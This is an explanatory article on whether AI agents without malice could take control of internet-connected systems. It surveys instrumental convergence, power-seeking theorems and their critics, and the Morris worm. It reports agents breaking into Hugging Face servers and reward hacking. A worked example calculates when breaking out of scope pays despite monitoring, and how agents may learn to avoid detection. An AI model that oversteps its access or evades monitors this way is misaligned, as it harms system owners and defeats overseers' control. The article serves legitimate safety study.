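# Could an AI without malicious goals take control of internet-connected systems?

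## What is the fear, and what does it assume?

Some AI researchers, company heads and government advisers fear that an AI could take control of computers on the internet, and the services that run on them, without wishing anyone harm. Those computers run hospitals, banks, power grids and water supplies. On this view, an AI might seize some of them because controlling them would help it finish a job that a person had given it. The question belongs partly to AI safety, which studies how AI systems come to behave in ways their makers did not want, and partly to computer security. Researchers in the two fields do not always agree on what would count as an answer.

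The fear is about *AI agents*. An agent is a model that someone gives a task and tools, and that takes many steps towards the task on its own. For example, an agent arranging a trip opens websites, compares fares, fills in forms and pays, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. An agent's *creators* are the developers who trained the model and the operators who set its tasks, though these may be different people with different wishes.

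### A chain of four claims

Without the scenarios that usually surround it, the fear comes down to four claims:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. They have connections to systems that matter.
3. Taking control of such systems can help with an ordinary task.
4. Nobody can say in advance when an AI will be able to do it.

The assumption that AI is growing more capable has the most evidence behind it. According to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters report on a United Nations assessment, the complexity of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, or grows roughly three- to eightfold a year. An AI that can handle complex tasks may still be unable to keep control of someone else's server for a month. But Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, argues that agents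 could overwhelm the internet's defences just by using human hackers' methods faster.

The claim about connections has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that an agent with a web browser shares a network with hospitals and banks, which is also true of anyone with an internet connection. The strong reading is that organisations give agents permission to use their systems. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* lists coding assistants that can rewrite a company's software, automated tools that can change user accounts, and agents with access to email and finance systems. These permissions make up an agent's *scope*, the systems it is authorised to use and the actions it is authorised to take. When developers test an agent they do not yet trust, they usually put it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that should keep a program away from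 outside systems.

An ordinary task could lead an agent outside its scope. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, gives the example of an agent told to collect data, which may break into websites to get data it could not otherwise have. The break-in would be an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal.

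The last claim is that people understand little of what happens inside AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that it is only "a tiny fraction" in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Anyone who accepts this claim cannot confidently predict when AI will take control or confidently rule it out. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which presents the findings of 40 experts under a UN mandate, takes this position. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, and it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

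None of the four claims involves malice (wanting harm to others for its own sake), hatred or consciousness. If the argument works, it works even for a machine with no inner life, as long as the machine picks its steps by how well they serve its task. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technology, compares rogue agents to an invasive species in a delicate ecosystem. An invasive plant can crowd out its neighbours without wishing them harm. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, thinks people could lose control of an AI when three conditions hold together, none of which is malice: its goal conflicts with what they intended, it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so.

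The four claims imply an actual takeover only if one also assumes that owners, defenders and the developers' own safeguards would all fail to stop it. Much of the resistance from security researchers is to this assumption, which those who voice the fear often leave unstated.

### What "growing" can mean

People who talk about a growing AI may mean several things, most obviously a better model that solves problems its predecessor could not.

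Another is more copies of the same model running at once. Amodei has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes as millions of AI systems working together at machine speed. Copies need computing power, so a company can run only as many copies of its own model as its hardware allows. If the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, other people with the hardware can run copies too. People worry most about *self-replication*, in which an AI installs a working copy of itself, or of a different model, on another machine.

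An AI system can gain permissions without any change to its model. An administrator who gives an assistant write access to the payroll increases what it can do, but testing the model won't reveal the change. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* describes this happening in consumer products, with ChatGPT's agents getting more access to personal information and more chances to complete complicated tasks with less direct supervision. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a back-and-forth chat, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away.

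Finally, AI can help to build its successor. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Writing code is a smaller task than deciding what to build, so this is well short of an AI designing its successor unaided. But better tools can still help developers produce better models sooner.

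### Degrees of control

The phrase "take over" is vague. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, says the useful question is what it "means operationally" (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). One way to answer this question is to separate five degrees of control.

| Degree of control | What it amounts to | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
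| Reaching a system | It answers when contacted | A customer opens a bank's login page |
| Running code on it | One's own program executes there | An employee opens an infected attachment, and a stranger's program starts up on the office laptop |
| Administering it | The power to install software, read every file and change other people's access | A school technician resets a teacher's password |
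| Keeping it against its owner's wishes | The owner cannot get the intruder out, or does not know that there is one | A dismissed employee changes the password to a shop's website, and the shopkeeper cannot get back in |
| Holding many systems at once | Common direction over machines that belong to different people | Thousands of home cameras flood a website with requests at one person's command |

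In July 2026, agents from the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on dozens of servers and gained full administrator access to one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The intrusion was serious, but it fell far short of taking control of the internet.

The last row of the table measures breadth while the others measure depth, so the rows don't form a single scale. An intruder can have a lot of one and little of the other. A *botnet*, a large group of hijacked devices under common direction, may have only limited control over each device. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help, can spread widely and do nothing else. An intruder can also keep control of a system without a struggle with its owner. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical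 global infrastructure*, Aguirre imagines an AI that runs on outside hardware. The people who pay for the hardware could switch it off at any time, but they have no reason to because they don't know the AI is there.

"Control" has a second sense in these discussions. By *loss of control* the UN panel means that people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. This sense concerns people's control over an AI, whereas the table concerns an AI's control over other computers. An agent can take control of other computers while people still control it, as when it hijacks a thousand servers on its operator's orders and stops when the operator tells it to. The fear in its full form is that an agent will hold systems it was never given and nobody will be able to make it release them.

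### Four sources of harm

When an AI does damage online, commentators tend to reach for the word "rogue", which runs together at least four different causes.

The chain of claims does not require a malicious AI, meaning one that wants people to suffer, though fiction has many. Even the July breach does not seem to be an example of malice. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* says the models were probably not acting out of "spontaneous malice".

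*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what its creators intend. It can begin in training, when an automatic checker scores a model's answers. *Топ-5 киберугроз*, a survey of cyber threats in the Russian magazine *Эксперт*, compares this scoring to school marks: if the checker cannot tell an honest solution from a copied one, both earn the same mark, and the model learns that copying works. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

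In nearly the opposite case, an AI faithfully serves someone's harmful aims. An AI has *intent alignment* if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others. An agent that empties pensioners' bank accounts for a thief may be perfectly aligned with the thief. Sabin reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic have documented hackers, some working for states and some for money, who use swarms of agents to automate their attacks. Their motive is mostly profit or espionage, so the hackers, like the AI, may lack malice in the strict sense.

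An accident can cause widespread disruption without anyone intending it. In 2024 a faulty software update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. People can also mistake an accident for something more sinister. After outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK attributes the outages to a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

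The distinction between accident and misalignment matters because the two need different remedies. The UN panel, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, notes that greater competence often fixes ordinary errors, such as a wrong answer from a system that misunderstood the question. Greater competence can make matters worse when a capable system consistently works towards a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. Some cases are hard to classify. Vardi's data-collecting agent is misaligned by the definition above, because its operator presumably never meant it to break in anywhere, but it could also be called obedient, since it follows its instruction to the letter.

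### From Turing to September 2026

The idea that machines might take control is older than the internet. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He borrowed the idea from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants ban machinery as a precaution. Turing's argument was only about the machines' capability, and there was no network in 1951 for them to spread through.

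Later writers added that a machine could seek power without malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a very intelligent machine might treat power as a means to its goals without craving it as a human would. The physicist Stephen Hawking made the same point when he wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." The concern about connected systems came with the internet and, more recently, with AI agents that can act on it.

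By 2026 official bodies had taken up the worry. In July the UN panel's preliminary report found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, Rudaw reported. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, warning that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reported his forecast alongside critics' complaint that earlier warnings were hype. On 21 September the panel published its brief on the July breach, and 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction.

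This fear has little in common with popular stories of robot rebellion, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial servants rise up in anger and kill most of humanity. It involves no anger or uprising, and probably no robots. Some less famous stories are closer to it. In *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots are ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, and they obey so thoroughly that people may no longer do anything with the slightest risk of injury. In the novel *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer given the task of preventing war concludes that it should rule the world.

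### The main camps

Amodei and others inside the AI companies think a dangerous swarm could be close and want to slow development so that safety work can catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, one of the most worried, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above ten per cent. Many security practitioners regard a takeover of the whole internet as implausible. Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and asks to see the steps between concept and reality. Some researchers blame the people in charge. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, for example, describes the July breach as negligence. Others, including Vardi, expect smaller disasters. Vardi worries most that an out-of-control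 AI will set off an industrial accident.

The political camps disagree about how much proof to require before acting. *Precautionary principles* allow or require protective action before anyone has shown that a serious harm is likely. Their supporters can point to what UNRIC's *AI explained* calls the "evidence dilemma," in which governments need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي*, President Donald Trump has dismissed the alarm as a hoax and promises to support the industry without holding it back.

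## Why would an AI without malice take over systems it was not given?

The usual answer is that controlling other people's computers would help an AI with almost any job. The underlying idea, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different goals tend to need the same things to achieve them. A violinist and a restaurant owner have different goals, but both benefit from money, good health and a working telephone. If AI agents are similar, someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still guess some of what it will try to get.

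### The argument step by step

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) is an early argument that an AI with harmless goals can still be harmful. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect themselves from damage and resist changes to their goals, unless designers explicitly counteract these "drives".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, shares the idea but finds the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests an urge. Hardly anyone has an urge to fill in a tax return. People do it because they would otherwise get into trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. His version of the argument has roughly five steps:

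1. An agent picks its actions by how well they serve its final goal, which is whatever it pursues for its own sake.
2. Intelligence does not settle what the final goal is. A very capable agent might aim to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach.
3. Some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists survival, keeping the same final goal, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.
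4. A capable agent is likely to notice that these things would help.
5. Many capable agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

Computing power, access to closed systems, money and continued operation would all be useful to an agent on the internet. Suppose one agent is translating a novel, another is looking for a new antibiotic and a third is running a shop's advertising. More computing power would let them try more drafts, molecules or slogans. Closed systems might hold a publisher's glossary, unpublished trial data or a rival's customer list. Money would buy whatever they could not get free, and none of them would finish if someone switched it off halfway.

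The weak point is the step from "this would help" to "the agent will pursue it", because something can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. Bostrom attaches several conditions to this step. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may do better without them, and one that starts late may find that its competitors already hold everything within reach. His conclusion that an agent calculating the digits of pi would have reason to acquire resources without limit applies mainly to a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand very easily. An agent that shares the internet with system owners, security teams and other agents is in a very different position.

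### A worked example

Whether an agent benefits from breaking into an outside system depends heavily on the penalty for getting caught. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for solving a task. If it stays inside its scope, it solves the task with probability 0.3. If it breaks into an outside system and uses what it finds there, it solves the task with probability 0.9. The operator catches the break-in with probability *q*, in which case the agent loses *c* points.

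Staying inside is worth 0.3 points on average, and crossing the line is worth 0.9 − *qc*. The agent therefore gains by crossing whenever

*qc* < 0.6.

With a penalty of 2 points, breaking into an outside system raises the agent's expected score as long as the operator catches fewer than 30 per cent of break-ins. This calculation leaves out the harm to the system's owner, which affects the agent's choice only if it makes detection more likely or the penalty heavier.

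The table shows the effect of changing one number while keeping the others fixed. The penalty is 2 points unless the row gives a different one.

| Change to the example | Crossing pays if the operator catches |
|---|---|
| No change | Fewer than 30% of break-ins |
| Success inside the scope rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | Fewer than 5% |
| Success by way of the outside system falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | Fewer than 10% |
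| The penalty rises from 2 points to 12 | Fewer than 5% |
| The agent has an aversion to trespass worth 0.4 points | Fewer than 10% |
| The agent has an aversion to trespass worth 0.7 points | Crossing never pays |
| The task is worth 10 points instead of 1 | Crossing always pays |

Training can change several of these numbers at once. An agent that gets better at its job has less to gain from a break-in, which can make one less likely. But the same training may also make the agent better at breaking in or harder to notice. Operators also tend to give more capable agents harder tasks, which brings the chance of success within the scope back down.

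Supervision changes *q*. Closer monitoring that catches 40 per cent of break-ins instead of 20 per cent would reverse the decision in the original example. But monitoring only works if the agent loses something it cares about when it is caught. Suppose the operator's penalty is to shut the agent down once the task is over. If the agent gives no weight to anything after the task, *c* is zero and no amount of monitoring will deter it. Cancelling the point it gained by breaking in would help more. The agent would then do better by not breaking in once the operator catches more than two thirds of break-ins, even with no further penalty.

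An aversion to trespass, unlike a penalty, applies whether or not anyone is watching. If it is worth *a* points, the agent breaks in only when *a* + *qc* < 0.6, so when *q* is zero, only *a* still deters it. But it is hard to verify that an agent has this aversion. When developers punish the break-ins they detect, the agent may learn not to break in, or it may learn only to avoid being detected. It will behave the same way in either case until it meets a system where detection is unlikely.

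The last row of the table is relevant to whether an agent would keep a system after seizing it. If control of one server would help with ten such tasks, the gain is 6 points, and a single risk of a 2-point penalty no longer deters the agent much. An agent that cares only about its current task has no such reason to keep the server.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent can take actions that lead to other states, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function* assigns points to each state. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as many points as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much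 weight later points get.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the best total that the agent can collect starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the points for being in *s*, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the points for each state are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average value of one random number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two random numbers.

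The theorems also require a symmetry between the agent's options. One option *contains a copy* of another if, after swapping the names of some states in pairs, everything the agent could do under the smaller option is also possible under the larger one. Assigning any reward function's values to the states in every possible order produces a set of reward functions. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many of these favour the larger option as favour the smaller one, provided the agent cannot reach the same states by another route.

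Shutdown is the simplest case. If an agent can end up in one of three places, A, B or shutdown, worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, there are six possible orders. Shutdown ranks first in two of them, and the other four reward the agent for staying switched on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it ranks first in only 1 per cent of the orders. For the same reason, most possible reward functions for the video game Pac-Man make it best not to die straight away, including many that are nothing like the game's real score.

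This result holds without assuming that machines have human ambitions, but it concerns optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe fully. Turner and colleagues point out that trained agents are rarely optimal, that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that their mathematics does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also note that counting every reshuffle equally ignores the fact that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some versions are more likely than others.

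Even within the model, more power is not always worth having. An appendix describes a small world in which one route keeps three endings open and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but if rewards are random, it is the best choice only a third of the time. An agent that prefers one of the two shared endings should take the more direct route. Similarly, seizing a server can be a detour if the agent already has what it needs to finish its task.

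### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Gallow's criticism in *Instrumental Divergence* rests on the difference between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the wealth and might fail anyway. Some reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

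Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, to test what follows from knowing nothing about an agent's goals. He proves that in a one-off choice, such an agent is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. No single course of action can therefore have more than a 50% chance of being chosen, since it would have to beat every alternative. So this approach can't show that an AI with unknown goals will almost certainly take a particular course of action. But many different courses of action can involve seizing computers, and the chance that the agent seizes computers is the sum of their chances.

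Gallow does find three biases, by which he means that the agent is more likely to choose certain options than it would be if it picked at random:

- Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the agent favours options that leave less to chance. An option with one sure result will be wonderful under some desires and terrible under others, whereas an option with many possible results tends to average out as middling, so the sure thing is more often the best on the list. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, the chances come out at about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
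- It favours keeping its present desires.
- It favours options that leave it more choices later.

He finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent running might leave more to chance than shutting it down.

Gallow and Turner's group reach different results partly because their models let agents care about different things. In Turner's model, an agent earns points for the states it visits. Gallow's agents can also care about the actions they take to reach those states, so an agent calculating pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations. Gallow's model seems better for questions of trespass, where the objection is often to the act itself. But random desires are a poor guide to what a trained agent wants. Gallow grants that training an AI for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he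 sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

Two recent papers defend a weaker form of convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to earlier work by the philosopher David Thorstad. He models choices as decision trees and assumes that agents maximise expected utility. He concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may predict little, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For instance, control of a bank's payment system would serve some goals better than control of a laboratory's computers, and other goals worse. The ranking becomes clearer when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an option that lets it bring about almost any outcome will suit almost any goal.

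*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. Its argument starts from premises about an agent's persistence, so it avoids Gallow's objection about how to assign probabilities to possible goals. But the paper accepts his point that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what an agent will do, because an agent with some reason to escape oversight may have a much stronger reason to continue its work.

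Other critics question individual steps of the original argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* holds that the argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If that paper is right, the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepted is also in doubt. This matters less than the dispute over resources for whether an AI would seize computers, because an agent can break into a server without caring whether its goals will change later.

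### From some power to a great deal

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how much power the argument would lead an agent to seek. He distinguishes three claims that writers often treat as one: that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that many agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Fewer still want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents will lack such competing concerns, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments do not show this.

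He doubts that the theorems of Turner and colleagues fill the gap. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which might explain why an AI bent on domination would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to dominate. He also proposes a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that the agent will tend to enter it, which gives developers an easy way to make an AI harmless. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of options was never a good guide to behaviour.

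Thorstad's last objection is to the reshuffling of rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would be a robber, but he was never close to having the swapped values, and a longer list of possible crimes would not bring him closer. Similarly, if an agent has learned to accept shutdown, the fact that it would resist under most reshuffles of its values does not show that it learned this by luck.

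How reassuring this is depends on what agents learn. Thorstad points to the moral understanding of language models. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it is scored on a hard task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so even though they could presumably have explained why breaking into someone else's servers is wrong.

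The fear that an AI will take over computers also doesn't depend on the strongest claim Thorstad considers. An agent could break into a hospital's network to complete one task without any interest in disempowering humanity. Thorstad's objections are strong evidence against the idea that almost any AI would seize the whole internet and refuse to release it. They do little to weaken the example of an agent that accepts a small risk of punishment for a better chance of success, because that agent seeks only as much power as is useful for its task.

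### Small tasks and trained habits

Many tasks have a natural end, and taking over computers would only get in the way of finishing them. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery.

Bostrom noted that an agent told to make 32 paperclips might finish them and then acquire more resources to keep checking the count, with smaller and smaller benefits each time. But he added that it would do this only if checking had no relevant drawback and the agent had nothing better to do. A modest penalty is often enough to stop it. Suppose an agent gets one point for completing its task and is 99 per cent sure it has succeeded. If breaking into another system would let it run a check that raised its chance to 99.9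 per cent, the expected gain would be 0.009 points. If getting caught meant losing 2 points, even a 0.5 per cent chance of being caught would deter it, because the expected loss would be 0.01 points. Time limits and charges for computing power also discourage extra checking. The danger is greater with tasks that are open-ended or very hard, where the agent is still far from success after trying everything it has permission to do.

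Real agents may not make this kind of calculation. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that AI agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them, and an agent trained on millions of examples may simply have habits. An agent that habitually stops when its request is refused behaves as if it were strongly averse to trespass, even when breaking in would help it complete its task.

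But training by trial and error strengthens whatever habits earned more points on average. In the worked example, that means crossing the line, as long as *qc* stays below 0.6 during training. An agent could learn a habit of trying every locked door without ever weighing the consequences or forming a plan to gain power. Trained habits therefore weaken the prediction that an AI will reason its way to seizing computers, but they can make a break-in either more or less likely.

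### How strong a tendency?

These objections rule out near-certainty that an AI would seize systems it was not given. That conclusion would require assuming that agents pursue their goals without limit, that seizing systems has little downside for them, and that they have no strong aversion to doing so. Neither the theorems nor our ignorance of an agent's goals justifies those assumptions. The objections still leave a tendency to seize systems, which depends on the agent's goals, its options and the drawbacks it sees in each option. An agent is most likely to seize an outside system when its task is hard to finish honestly, a useful system is within reach, detection is unlikely and training has given it no aversion to trespass.

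A conditional tendency can still be dangerous, because the conditions can change after testing. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal would stop once something else served that goal better. In the example, the same agent that behaves well when the operator catches 40 per cent of break-ins would start breaking in if it moved to a network where the operator catches 20 per cent. Even a weak tendency can be dangerous when people run agents in large numbers. If all the conditions hold in one run out of ten thousand, a company that runs a million tasks a week should expect about a hundred break-ins a week.

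## Can an AI do harm by serving its creators faithfully?

An agent that breaks into someone else's server to finish its task may still be serving the person who assigned it. Whether that makes it faithful depends on what it is supposed to serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists several possibilities, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. For an agent on the internet, the main candidates are the literal instruction, what the operator meant by it, what is good for the operator, and what is good for everyone the agent affects.

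### One order, four readings

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets tells an agent to keep its website online no matter what. When tickets for a popular tour go on sale, so many people visit the site that it starts to fail. The site shares rented computers with a charity's crisis helpline, and the agent discovers that it can take the helpline's share of the computing power. The ticket company's owner wouldn't mind, but the hosting firm would cancel the contract if it found out.

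| What the agent serves | What it does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The literal instruction | Replaces the site with a blank page, which stays online however many people visit | The company and everyone who wants a ticket |
| The owner's intention | Keeps every ticket on sale by taking the helpline's computing power | People calling the helpline |
| The owner's interest | Leaves the helpline alone to protect the contract, and offers only the most expensive tickets until the rush is over | Fans who cannot afford them |
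| The interest of everyone affected | Leaves the helpline alone and puts all visitors in a queue | The company, because some people give up waiting |

The conduct does not improve steadily from top to bottom. The agent that serves the owner's interest spares the helpline only because of the contract, and would take the computing power if the hosting firm could never find out. It also overrules the owner, which is worrying when it has access to a company's systems. The agent that serves everyone has to decide how much a missed concert counts against a missed call, and people disagree about how to weigh such losses. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, therefore thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the one true morality.

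Developers have mostly avoided this question by giving users what their choices suggest they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that what users want can be misinformed or harmful, and asks whether developers should also consider people other than the user.

### When the instruction leaves something out

A machine that does exactly what people asked can ruin them if they asked for the wrong thing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory programmed to maximise output. Its owner may go bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compares such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation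 for his son's death in factory machinery.

Wiener's warning also assumed that machines would act too quickly for people to notice a badly chosen purpose and step in to limit the damage. People might be able to switch a machine off but lack the information to know that they should. He compared them to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense what position his body is in. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

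The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) using King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. Russell has also explained why leaving something out of an objective can be so harmful. A machine that maximises an objective may change things the objective doesn't cover. If one of those things uses resources that could serve the objective, the machine has a reason to take all of those resources.

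Suppose the ticket company's agent divides 100 processors between running the website and backing up customer records. The owner would happily accept a few more seconds of downtime a year in exchange for good backups. But if the agent's objective counts only time online, and each extra processor improves that even slightly, the agent scores highest by giving all 100 to the website and none to backups.

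Gabriel describes an agent that developers trained to get a high score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The damage was trivial, and the developers could see what the boat was doing. But on the internet, a program with a badly chosen rule can spread beyond its creator's reach before anyone understands what is wrong.

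### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program began breaking into computers on the internet, copying itself and trying to infect more (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). Its author, Cornell University student Robert Tappan Morris, said he wanted to find out how big the network was (Radware, *Morris Worm*).

A program that counts computers needs only one copy on each. Morris therefore had the worm check each computer for an existing copy and move on if the computer reported one. But he worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy. Court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* show that he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy.

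One in seven was far too often, because the extra copies made copies too. If every computer already has the worm and each copy contacts seven computers an hour, one of those contacts produces another copy on average, so the number of copies doubles every hour. After ten hours there are about a thousand copies for every one at the start. With a rule of one in 700, the number would have grown by only about 10 per cent. The real worm would not have kept up such a pace, because it slowed down the computers it was running on, but its growth still depended heavily on a number that Morris apparently chose without testing.

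The worm disrupted connections for several days. Computerwoche's *Morris worm turns 20* reports that the US Defense Department and other organisations disconnected from the network to avoid infection, which also cut off the channel people were using to coordinate repairs. According to the appeals court that later heard Morris's case, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

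Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual estimate is about 6,000, or a tenth of the network. The size of the network is fairly well established. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) puts it at 60,000 computers, and Spafford puts it slightly higher. The share infected is much less certain. The programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with the figure of a tenth, and that it was a guess. If the true share was 5 or 15 per cent, the worm infected 3,000 or 9,000 computers.

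Morris's intentions are also in dispute. The appeals court described his goal as demonstrating weaknesses in computer security, which is different from measuring the network. He released the worm from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. That suggests he knew people would object, though he could have expected this without wanting to cause damage. The court didn't have to settle the matter when it upheld his conviction in 1991, because it held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter computers without authorisation, not that he meant to harm them.

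The worm is only a partial precedent for AI. It could not interpret Morris's wishes or look for another way to count computers, and Morris himself wrote the rule that failed. A better rule would have prevented the congestion, but the worm would still have run on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

### Would an AI that understands language know better?

The machines in these examples took instructions literally, and current language models mostly don't. An AI agent asked for the cheapest flight to Rome is unlikely to book one with a forty-hour stopover. Designers have long wanted machines that respond to what users mean. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a command on an old programming machine called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". When users made a mistake, it tried to guess what they had meant to do, and it worked surprisingly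 often. An AI that has read millions of conversations should be far better at guessing. On this view, an agent told to keep a website online would know that the owner does not want a blank page.

This is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI will behave like the magic in "The Monkey's Paw". But an AI can understand a limit without respecting it, so GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer was weak evidence of how it would act. Similarly, the CoastRunners agent might not have finished the race even if it had been able to read the rules.

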